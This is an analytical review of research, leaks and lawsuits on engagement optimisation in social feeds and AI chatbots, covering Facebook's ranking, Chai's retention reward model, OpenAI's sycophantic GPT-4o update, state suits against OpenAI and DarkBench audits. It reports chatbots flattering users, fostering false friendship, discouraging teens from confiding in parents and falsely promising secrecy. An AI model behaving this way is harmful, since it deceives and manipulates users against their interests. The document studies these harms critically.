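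Facebook's handling of reshares is a clearer case of a company protecting engagement. Part of the ranking formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on or share it. In early tests, reducing this boost for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending it. According to the memo she wrote after presenting the options at a meeting, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Her first-hand account shows that the chief executive knew of the possible benefit and made the launch conditional on engagement, but it doesn't show how much the change would have reduced engagement.

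Another internal document, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a month-long test in countries at risk of violence. The test compared three ways of slowing reshares or reducing their influence. It included 3% of users, spread across the three measures, and another 1% as a comparison group. The designers wanted to know which measure worked best against inflammatory content, and intended the measures for crises.

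Facebook disputed the larger charge that it had divided society. Its spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will exploit any optimisation and a team was working to limit the damage. Stone's point is fair, and none of the documents measures how much the change altered anyone's politics. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

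### How to read a leaked post

Some of the leaked documents deserve less weight than Stepanov's memo. A former employee who had worked on safety at Facebook told the newsletter Platformer, in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, that most of the documents are posts and comment threads from the company's internal social network. Anyone could write there about anything, and many people discussed decisions they had no part in. The released copies hide most names and job titles, so readers often can't tell whether a comment came from a senior data scientist or from someone who was procrastinating.

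A slideshow from May 2018 called "Is Ranking Good?" contains both a claim based on experiments and a theory about friendship. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published it with 36 other files in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The slideshow's author wrote that use drops immediately wherever Facebook turns ranking off, and cited extensive experimental evidence. The author also argued that ranking devalues friendship, because adding a friend has no downside if the software will hide their dull posts. Colleagues disagreed with this theory in the comments, and the slideshow's readers have no experiment to check it against.

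Reporters can also make mistakes with simple figures such as the point values. Metz reports that a reply to an event invitation earned 15 points, whereas Hagey and Horwitz list one kind of reply at 5 points and another at 30. A more serious problem is that Haugen chose which documents to copy. Someone gathering evidence of harm has little reason to copy memos about changes that went well, so the collection is unsuitable for estimating how often Facebook put engagement first.

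### The Los Angeles verdict

A 20-year-old woman, identified in court as Kaley or KGM, sued over social media use that began in childhood. She said she had become addicted and that this had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled before the trial, leaving Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube as defendants.

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on features the companies had designed themselves. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), these included infinite scroll and autoplay. Her lawyers argued that such features could lead people to use the platforms for longer and less intentionally.

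Meta argued that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube argued that it is a video service, not social media, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. Lawyers for both companies objected throughout the five-week trial that the evidence was straying into content.

In March 2026 the jury found that both companies' negligence had been a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July, with their arguments to follow. Appeal courts mostly deal with questions of law, so a reversal could rest on Section 230 without deciding whether autoplay harms anyone.

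The verdict is weaker evidence about social media in general than its publicity suggests. A substantial factor need not be the only cause, so the jury could accept that Kaley's troubles were complex and still find for her. But the jurors considered only her case, and nobody could show them how she would have fared without autoplay. The law also distinguishes design from content, but their effects are hard to separate. An endless feed of posts that bored her would not have kept her scrolling, and the same posts might have held her attention for less time if the feed had ended. A jury can't vary one while holding the other constant, as an experiment can.

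Kaley's case could influence thousands of similar ones. A day before the verdict, a New Mexico jury had found for the state over harm to children on Meta's platforms and set a $375 million penalty, which Meta also said it would appeal. In August Meta settled with nearly every US state halfway through a trial over whether it had hidden or played down harm to minors, so the jury never decided that question. Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* puts the cost at up to $17.1 billion. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* gives a higher figure and adds that Meta pays in full only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions. The size of the settlement suggests that Meta took the risk of losing seriously. The deal, which needed a court's approval, includes a default limit of two hours a day for users under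 18, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026).

### A chatbot tuned for longer conversations

Chai Research voluntarily published its equivalent of the point values that a whistleblower revealed at Facebook. Chai runs a companion app, a chatbot product built mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, where users talk to invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made its chatbot more enjoyable or harder to stop talking to, depending on how one interprets the results.

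The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that Chai had trained further on novels. It wrote four possible replies to each user message. A much smaller reward model estimated how likely each reply was to keep the user talking, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. Chai didn't have to pay anyone to rate replies. In the simplest version, it counted a past reply as engaging if the user wrote back and as a failure if the conversation ended there. This method did not change the chatbot itself, but Chai described it as a first step towards training the chatbot on the same scores.

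Chai then ran A/B tests on its users. In one 30-day test, it compared three reward models with a version of the app that had none:

| The reward model predicted that the user would | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would otherwise have come back on day 30, a rise of 30.3% means about 13% did. With a larger set of training examples, conversations grew by about half. The largest increase given in the paper's summary is 70%.

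In the first row, the model that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back, which is a reason not to treat engagement as a single quantity. The gap between its return rate and the second model's is about twice the combined margin of error. Kleinberg and colleagues' theory offers one explanation, since a product that is merely hard to put down gives people longer visits that are less worth repeating. The test can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, which is that asking for a different reply is a direct sign of annoyance, and annoyed people leave.

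The study by Irvine and colleagues also can't show whether users were better off. It assumed that people who find replies captivating will talk for longer and return more often, but it didn't ask users about their wellbeing. Nor does it describe the winning replies, which might have been better stories or pleas not to go. Conversation length also depends on more than what the replies say, since an artificial delay of one second cut it by about 3%. The paper is visibly a draft, with one improvement still given as "X%", so its exact figures deserve some caution.

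Irvine and colleagues provide strong evidence about what companies optimise social chatbots for. They call engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimise, and they say that companies often aim for retention. Their experiments involved real people, in groups of at least 10,000 for the retention tests, whereas Williams and colleagues used simulated users. A small reward model trained only on users' behaviour was enough to change how long they talked and whether they came back.

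### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT is a general assistant, and OpenAI has not published anything as frank about optimising for use as Chai's paper. The most detailed public record of how user approval affected ChatGPT concerns a failed update to GPT-4o, the model behind it at the time. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday the 27th, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

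OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

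An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings carry 20% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If they carry 40%, the flattering reply does, 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply comes out ahead once the ratings count for more than a third. This can happen without anyone deciding that flattery is good, and even when every signal is useful by itself. OpenAI points out, for instance, that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

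OpenAI's checks before launch missed the model's sycophancy for different reasons. The standard tests gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small A/B test also gave good results, because the users in it liked the new model. OpenAI's A/B tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use, so this one relied on much the same kind of approval as the new training signal. If users reward flattery, collecting more of their ratings will not expose it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the good test results over their impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

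This admission is credible because it embarrasses the company. OpenAI's explanation of what caused the sycophancy is less certain. The company calls it an early assessment and describes no comparison with a version of the update that left out users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also made several other changes, including one to how the model used its memory of users, which OpenAI thinks can make sycophancy worse in some cases. The episode shows that a sycophantic model can pass a large developer's tests and please its trial users, but not how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. Nor is it evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase use for its own sake, since usage patterns were only one of the things its A/B tests measured.

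OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This would probably help with flattery that people come to regret, but it could also reward changing what users want, a risk that also appears in the formal models.

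### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts under consumer protection laws. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which encouraged people to trust it and spend more time with it (People's Daily Online, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona adds that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to confide in it and at times discouraged them from telling their parents or friends. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about how well it tests for safety.

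OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Its statement, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), mentions parental controls and reminders to take breaks. In August OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of the incidents in the complaints may date from before then. The states reply that the current version may be no safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

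These are allegations, and lawyers write complaints to persuade. They pick the worst conversations from a product that has nearly half of the American chatbot market, so the examples can't show how common such conversations are. The states also combine two claims that need different evidence. Transcripts can show that ChatGPT agreed with a deluded user. To show that OpenAI made it agreeable in order to keep people talking, the states would need records of what the company was trying to increase and what it gave up to do so, like Stepanov's memo at Facebook. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update supports part of this second claim, because it establishes that the company trained on users' approval and released a model despite its testers' doubts. It also gives OpenAI a defence, since the company withdrew that model within days.

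## Experiments on people who use social media

Researchers run experiments to find out how users would have fared with a different feed, which company records can't show. They change some people's feeds or pay people to use social media less. They ran most of these experiments without the platforms' help, using browser extensions, phone apps and payments. Nearly all the participants were adults, so the results provide little evidence about the claims of harm to children that reached the courts.

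### Do people want what the ranking picks?

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter over two weeks in February 2023, before it became X. The researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten posts in each user's ranked feed, along with the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated all the posts, mixed together in random order. The newest posts reflect whom a person has chosen to follow, so comparing the two sets shows what the ranking adds to that choice.

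Milli and colleagues give their results in standard deviations (SD), as do most of the studies below. An SD is a unit based on how much something normally varies. If a quantity follows a bell curve, a rise of 0.5 SD moves a case from the middle to above about 69% of the others, while a rise of 0.1 SD moves it above only about 54%.

Ranked posts expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political posts. They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (0.24 SD each). After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). The researchers had predicted that the ranked feed would make readers happier and less angry, because Twitter tested its rankings by measuring whether people came back. Readers reported more happiness (0.12 SD), but also more anger (0.27 SD), sadness and anxiety.

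Users wanted to see posts like the ranked ones only slightly more than posts like the newest ones (0.06 SD), and for political posts they preferred the newest (0.18 SD). Yet in Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the ranked feed. Users' stated and revealed preferences therefore seem to differ, although the A/B tests covered the whole feed and don't establish that people spent the extra time on the political posts they disliked.

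One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ten posts each user had rated highest out of about twenty. The selected posts expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship. But partisanship fell almost entirely because posts from the other political side were dropped, and hostility fell because attacks on the user's own side were dropped. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

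Users could only answer yes, no or indifferent, so many posts tied, and the first version of the feed broke ties at random. When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed had much less hostility and was no more one-sided than Twitter's. A platform could probably do better, because it has thousands of posts to choose from, while the researchers had only twenty, half of them already picked by Twitter's ranking. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

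### Hiding the toxic posts

Milli and colleagues asked people about posts but didn't change what they saw afterwards. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on a computer. For six weeks, a browser extension hid posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of them if software predicted that at least three in ten people would find the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. This removed 7% of what the group would have seen and hardly changed the mix of topics.

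Removing toxic posts lowered an index of engagement by 0.054 SD. On Facebook, treated participants spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (9%) and saw 27% fewer adverts. The researchers estimated the lost advertising revenue at $440 for the whole experiment, or roughly 60 cents per participant. The loss is small, but it is in the direction that critics of engagement ranking expected. Treated participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mostly social media such as Reddit, so a company that removes toxic posts may lose users' time to its rivals.

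Lower engagement could mean that people missed seeing the toxic posts. A second experiment, with 4,120 people, tested this by showing some of them more toxic posts than others. More toxicity made them 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for it. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts later. There was some evidence that they wanted more for hateful posts than for neutral ones, which suggests they disliked reading them. They wanted no more for posts with swearing, and found these more entertaining than the clean versions. So hateful posts can hold the attention of people who would rather not see them, but a filter that doesn't distinguish hate from swearing will also remove posts people enjoy.

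The extension may have delayed the page slightly, and the delay itself could have put people off. The researchers registered a further test of this in January 2026, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Perception of browser extension* (2026). Their pilot suggested that the delay makes no difference.

### Paying people to stop

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment on whether people use social media more than they would choose to. In 2020, the researchers installed an app on the phones of 1,933 American adults to track their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, this group still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the others, which suggests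 that part of ordinary use is habit.

The experiment also let a random group set daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Without being paid to, 89% set limits, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. Someone who always stuck to their plans would have no reason to pay for a tool that only restricts what they can do.

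Allcott and colleagues fed these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes for 22% of people and over 100 minutes for 13%. The 31% figure is probably the best estimate of how far real use exceeds what people would choose in advance. However, it depends on the model, and the effect would likely have been smaller if the researchers had not walked participants through setting their limits. The sample was recruited through Facebook adverts, but reweighting it to match the US population raised the estimate.

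The 31% figure does not measure the effect of engagement optimisation. Everyone in the experiment had the same feeds, so the results can't separate the effect of autoplay or ranking from the appeal that any pleasant pastime has for a tired person. Respondents also reported trouble controlling how much they exercise, save and eat. To attribute the excess use to a particular feature, researchers would have to remove that feature for half the participants.

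### Are people happier without it?

Cutting back on social media improved well-being slightly, on average. In the phone experiment, payment raised overall well-being by 0.09 SD, mainly through better concentration, and the limits raised it by 0.04 SD, which could be chance. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a randomly chosen group from a pool of 2,743 users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Well-being again rose by 0.09 SD. People who left Facebook spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised.

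People who took a break from Facebook also used it less after the experiment. Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* reports that the payment they would accept to stay away fell by 14%. Perhaps they had overestimated how much they would miss it, or perhaps the habit had weakened. In either case, the price people put on a product they use habitually is a poor guide to its value to them.

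A much larger study before the 2020 election found smaller effects. It included nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users, according to Northeastern University. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) compared people who left for six weeks with people who left for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD on Facebook and 0.041 SD on Instagram. An improvement of 0.060 SD would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Participants in such experiments know that they have left, so some of the improvement may come from expecting to feel better. On the other hand, some people may benefit much more than the average, and a few weeks may be too short for someone to rebuild a social life elsewhere.

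### Wishing the platform away

When a person leaves Instagram for a month, their friends are still on it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 US college students to put prices on four weeks of TikTok or Instagram, to find out what people would choose if everyone could leave together.

The method gives students a reason to answer honestly. Each student states the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their account, and the researchers then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the student's price, the student gets the offered amount and deactivates. Otherwise nothing happens. A student who names too high a price may therefore miss an offer they would have liked, and one who names too low a price may have to deactivate for less than they wanted.

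The students first named a price for leaving the platform by themselves. Then they named one for leaving when the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to leave. Finally, they said what they would pay, or want to be paid, for all participants, including themselves, to deactivate. A negative value in the table means the average student would pay to have the platform gone.

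| Average value of four weeks of the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To users, if other students stay | $55 | $47 |
| To users, if other students are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| To users, compared with everyone leaving | −$24 | −$6 |
| To users and non-users, compared with everyone leaving | −$43 | −$9 |

By the usual measure in the first row, TikTok is worth $55 a month to its users. But 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everybody to stop using the platform. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a trap, because each person is better off using the platform while others do, even if they would all prefer that nobody did. The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out. When the researchers repeated the exercise with map apps, people valued the apps even when the choice was for everyone to give them up, so neither a general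 dislike of technology companies nor a quirk of the method can explain the result.

The weak point is the students' last choice, which concerned a mass deactivation that would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two thirds of a university's students. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%. When a choice may never take effect, people can use it to express disapproval without expecting to live with the result. However, participants who thought the deactivation more likely valued the platform even less, which is evidence against this explanation. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been the ones most willing to give up the platforms.

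The TikTok result also depends on how the question is asked. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that when users were simply asked whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 57% of Instagram users said yes but only 33% of TikTok users did, which reverses the order of the two platforms. It seems safe to conclude that a large minority of users would rather the platforms were gone, but less safe to say that a majority would.

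Even a dull website without a clever ranking formula could create a trap like this if everybody's friends were on it. But the trap gives companies a reason to make staying away harder, for example by sending notifications about what friends are doing. It also undermines the argument that people must benefit from a product because they keep choosing it.

### What likes teach people to post

People on social media also write posts, and likes may train them much as ratings train an assistant. *A Computational Reward Learning Account of Social Media Engagement* (Lindström et al., 2021) analysed over a million posts by more than 4,000 people on Instagram and several hobby forums. If likes are rewards, people should post more often when likes come at a higher rate, as animals respond faster when food is more plentiful. A model of reward learning based on this idea predicted the timing of posts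 well. Popular people may post often for other reasons, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes and received likes that the researchers controlled. Participants posted faster when they got more likes.

In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues asked whether likes also affect what people say. They trained software to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. People whose outraged tweets drew more likes and shares than usual expressed more outrage afterwards. When feedback doubled, users expressed roughly 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. Users in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage to begin with and responded less to feedback, perhaps because they had already learned what their audience liked. In two experiments with 240 people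 in total, participants also learned from simulated feedback whether to choose outraged posts.

An effect of 2 to 3% is small, and whether it matters depends on whether it builds up over months or fades. The Twitter records can't show which. They also can't rule out coincidence, since a political scandal can make a user angrier and their followers more likely to like angry posts in the same week. The experiments rule this out, but they used an artificial platform where nobody's reputation was at stake.

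There is better evidence from real platforms for a related effect: people pick up the tone of what they read. The extension that hid toxic posts did not alter anything participants wrote, but their own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. This may have nothing to do with likes, since people who see fewer insults have fewer to answer.

### The 2020 election experiments

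The largest experiments on feeds and politics took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Andrew Guess and colleagues, 2023) compared users who were moved to a chronological feed for three months with users who kept the ranked one. The samples had 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less incivility. Their political attitudes and their feelings about the two parties did not measurably change.

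Two companion experiments on Facebook had similar results. In a study of 23,377 users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on attitudes. Removing reshared posts from the feed didn't detectably change opinions either.

These results are strong evidence that switching off Facebook's ranking would not quickly change anyone's politics, but critics have objected to drawing broader conclusions from them. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed in the experiment had less misinformation than usual. The comparison may therefore have understated the harm the ranking does at other times. Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, considered the research rigorous but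 described its independence as "by permission", because Meta controlled the data and knew what data it had.

Like companies' A/B tests, these experiments miss effects that reach both groups, as Milli and colleagues point out. If years of engagement ranking have led politicians to write angrier posts, users given a chronological feed will still see those posts, but in a different order.

### Switching the ranking on

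Most people in the Meta experiment had already used a ranked feed for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether switching from a chronological feed to a ranked one has a different effect from switching the other way. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the two feeds. The researchers paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. This produced two experiments, one on 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed and one on 3,759 who had been using the ranked one.

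Turning on the ranking increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (SD) and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. For example, people were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Turning it off had almost no effect on opinions (0.02 SD). Neither change affected which party people supported, how they felt about the parties, or their well-being.

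The explanation seems to be that the ranking changes whom people follow. X's ranking cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11% and raised the share from political activists from 22% to 27%. It favoured conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who switched to it began to follow conservative activists, so their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Somebody who then turned the ranking off would still see those posts. This would explain Meta's null result even if its ranking had already influenced users.

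It is also about the closest these experiments come to a preference shift as the formal models define it, because the ranking changed what people later chose for themselves. Nothing suggests that the software was optimising for this change, since following an account is an ordinary response to seeing it often.

The asymmetry may also have arisen because users who had chosen the chronological feed differed from the others. They were slightly older and better educated, and used X more. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but people who change a default setting may also differ in ways that surveys don't measure. The effects came mainly from Republicans and independents, and the experiment covered only one platform during one summer.

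Even the effect on engagement may vary from month to month. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to revisit the comparison and finds that a chronological feed would increase engagement in about a third of the months. It also finds that the feed consistently makes political debate less segregated, an effect on the whole network that a survey of individuals would miss.

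### Feeds built to calm people down

A chronological feed removes both the good and bad effects of ranking. Newer experiments keep the ranking but change which posts it prioritises. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. Moving these posts down made users feel warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

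In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five such rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Their study covered 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking promoted posts that software classified as compassionate, curious or well reasoned. Another did the same and demoted insults and moral outrage. The other three added posts from credible news sources, posts that defied political stereotypes, or posts that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to find valuable.

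Averaged over all five rankings, the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers' broader index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap had been growing by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so this would undo around two and a half years of that growth. Part of the change came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, so a weak effect on it could be due to chance, but all five rankings reduced it and the researchers had specified the test in advance. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

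The effect on time spent is harder to reconcile with the toxic-post experiment. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If X's ranking had already been maximising the time these users spent, outsiders with a browser extension should not have been able to increase it. Perhaps replacing a hostile post with something better reduces engagement less than hiding it does. X may also have been optimising for something other than time on a desktop computer, which is all the extension could measure or change.

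Users reported slightly worse experiences on the altered feeds (0.038 SD). The decline was largest on the feeds with added news and those with posts that defied stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, and that these posts displaced others from accounts people had chosen to follow. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD without a detectable loss in users' experience, although the study was too small to show that it was better than the other four rankings. The researchers expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because politicians and other creators would adapt to it. That is plausible, but an experiment that changes only some people's feeds cannot confirm it. Meta's research could not rule it out for the same reason.

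## Audits of websites and AI assistants

Many audits need no volunteers, whereas most of the experiments on social media needed hundreds or thousands. In an algorithm audit, researchers send a system many chosen inputs, record the outputs and infer something about how it works. The inputs can be visits to a website, questions to a chatbot or the activity of fake accounts. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes audits as a way to study algorithms whose owners keep the code and data private.

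Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) set an example for later audits in *Dark Patterns at Scale*. Their software visited 11,286 English-language shopping sites, where it opened product pages, filled a basket and went to the checkout. The researchers then grouped similar pieces of text and read through the groups to find dark patterns. According to *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022), they found 1,818 on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the total.

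They also checked whether some of the shops' claims were true. An auditor can test a countdown by waiting for it to run out and seeing whether the offer ends. On some sites the offer continued, which proves the countdown false without access to the shop's records. The 11% is probably an underestimate, because the software collected text and so missed tricks that depend on colour or layout.

Assistants are harder to audit than websites because they have no fixed set of pages to visit. Auditors have to decide what to ask, and then someone has to judge the answers.

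### DarkBench

In *DarkBench* (2025), Kran, Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure dark patterns in chatbots, as the crawl had in online shops. They defined six kinds of behaviour, wrote prompts to elicit each one, and had language models generate similar ones, for a total of 660. They sent each prompt once to each of 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Three of those models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then judged whether each of the 9,240 replies showed the behaviour, and human experts checked samples of the verdicts.

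| Behaviour | What the judges looked for | Average rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% | GPT-4o, 52% | Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, 94% |
| User retention | Fostering a false sense of friendship | 77% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% | Llama 3 70B, 97% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content on request | 55% | Claude 3 Opus, 15% | Mistral 7B, 86% |
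| Anthropomorphism | Posing as a person or as having feelings | 35% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1% | Mixtral 8x7B, 76% |
| Brand bias | Favouring its developer's products | 29% | Mistral 7B, 1% | GPT-4, 64% |
| Sycophancy | Being dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% | Claude 3 Opus, 1% | Mistral 7B, 32% |

The overall average was 48%, which isn't comparable with the 11% for shops. Mathur and colleagues recorded what any customer would come across, whereas Kran and colleagues tried to provoke bad behaviour. Their average measures how often the provocation worked, and ordinary users may see these behaviours much less often.

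The categories also measure different things. Some of the "sneaking" may be incompetence, because a model that is bad at summarising will change the meaning of a text whether or not the change benefits anyone. Writing misinformation for a user who asks for it is a safety problem, but it doesn't steer that user. The low figure for sycophancy depends heavily on the prompts. Yang and colleagues got far higher scores with their test of flattering advice.

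Another problem is that models used as judges may favour related models. The researchers used three judges partly for this reason, and the Gemini judge rated Google's models as less brand-biased than the other two judges did.

Kran and colleagues write in their summary that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". I don't think an audit can show this. Suppose GPT-4 ranks ChatGPT above its rivals. OpenAI may have trained it to do so, but ChatGPT was also the most famous chatbot of its time, and a model could have learned to favour it from ordinary web pages. Auditors could narrow this down by asking other companies' models the same question. If those also chose ChatGPT, its fame would be the more likely explanation. If only OpenAI's models chose it, something in OpenAI's training would probably be responsible, but the auditors still couldn't tell whether OpenAI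 had intended this.

All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the scores don't show which company's assistant behaves best today.

### Patterns in the finished product

Kran and colleagues couldn't systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, and they didn't examine buttons, menus or default settings. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, included these in its May 2026 report, *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) went through existing lists of dark patterns, kept those that could apply to chatbots and looked for examples in current products. They identified 37 patterns in five areas: the collection of personal data, misleading information, engagement at the expense of autonomy, false emotional connection, and pressure to spend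 money.

One of the best examples is the message ChatGPT shows to suggest a break after a long session. The button to continue is large and black and reads "Keep chatting". The option to stop is small text that reads "This was helpful", which doesn't make clear that it ends the session. Anyone can see and judge this message, as they can an online shop's checkout page.

Examples from conversations are weaker evidence, because a chatbot may answer differently next time. Joshi and colleagues present the replies they obtained as illustrations of what can happen and warn that others may not be able to reproduce them. When the researchers told Meta AI they wanted to share a secret and asked it to promise not to tell, it replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". Yet Meta can train its models on users' chats, and users can't opt out. The companion app Replika introduces itself to new users as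 a companion "that truly cares".

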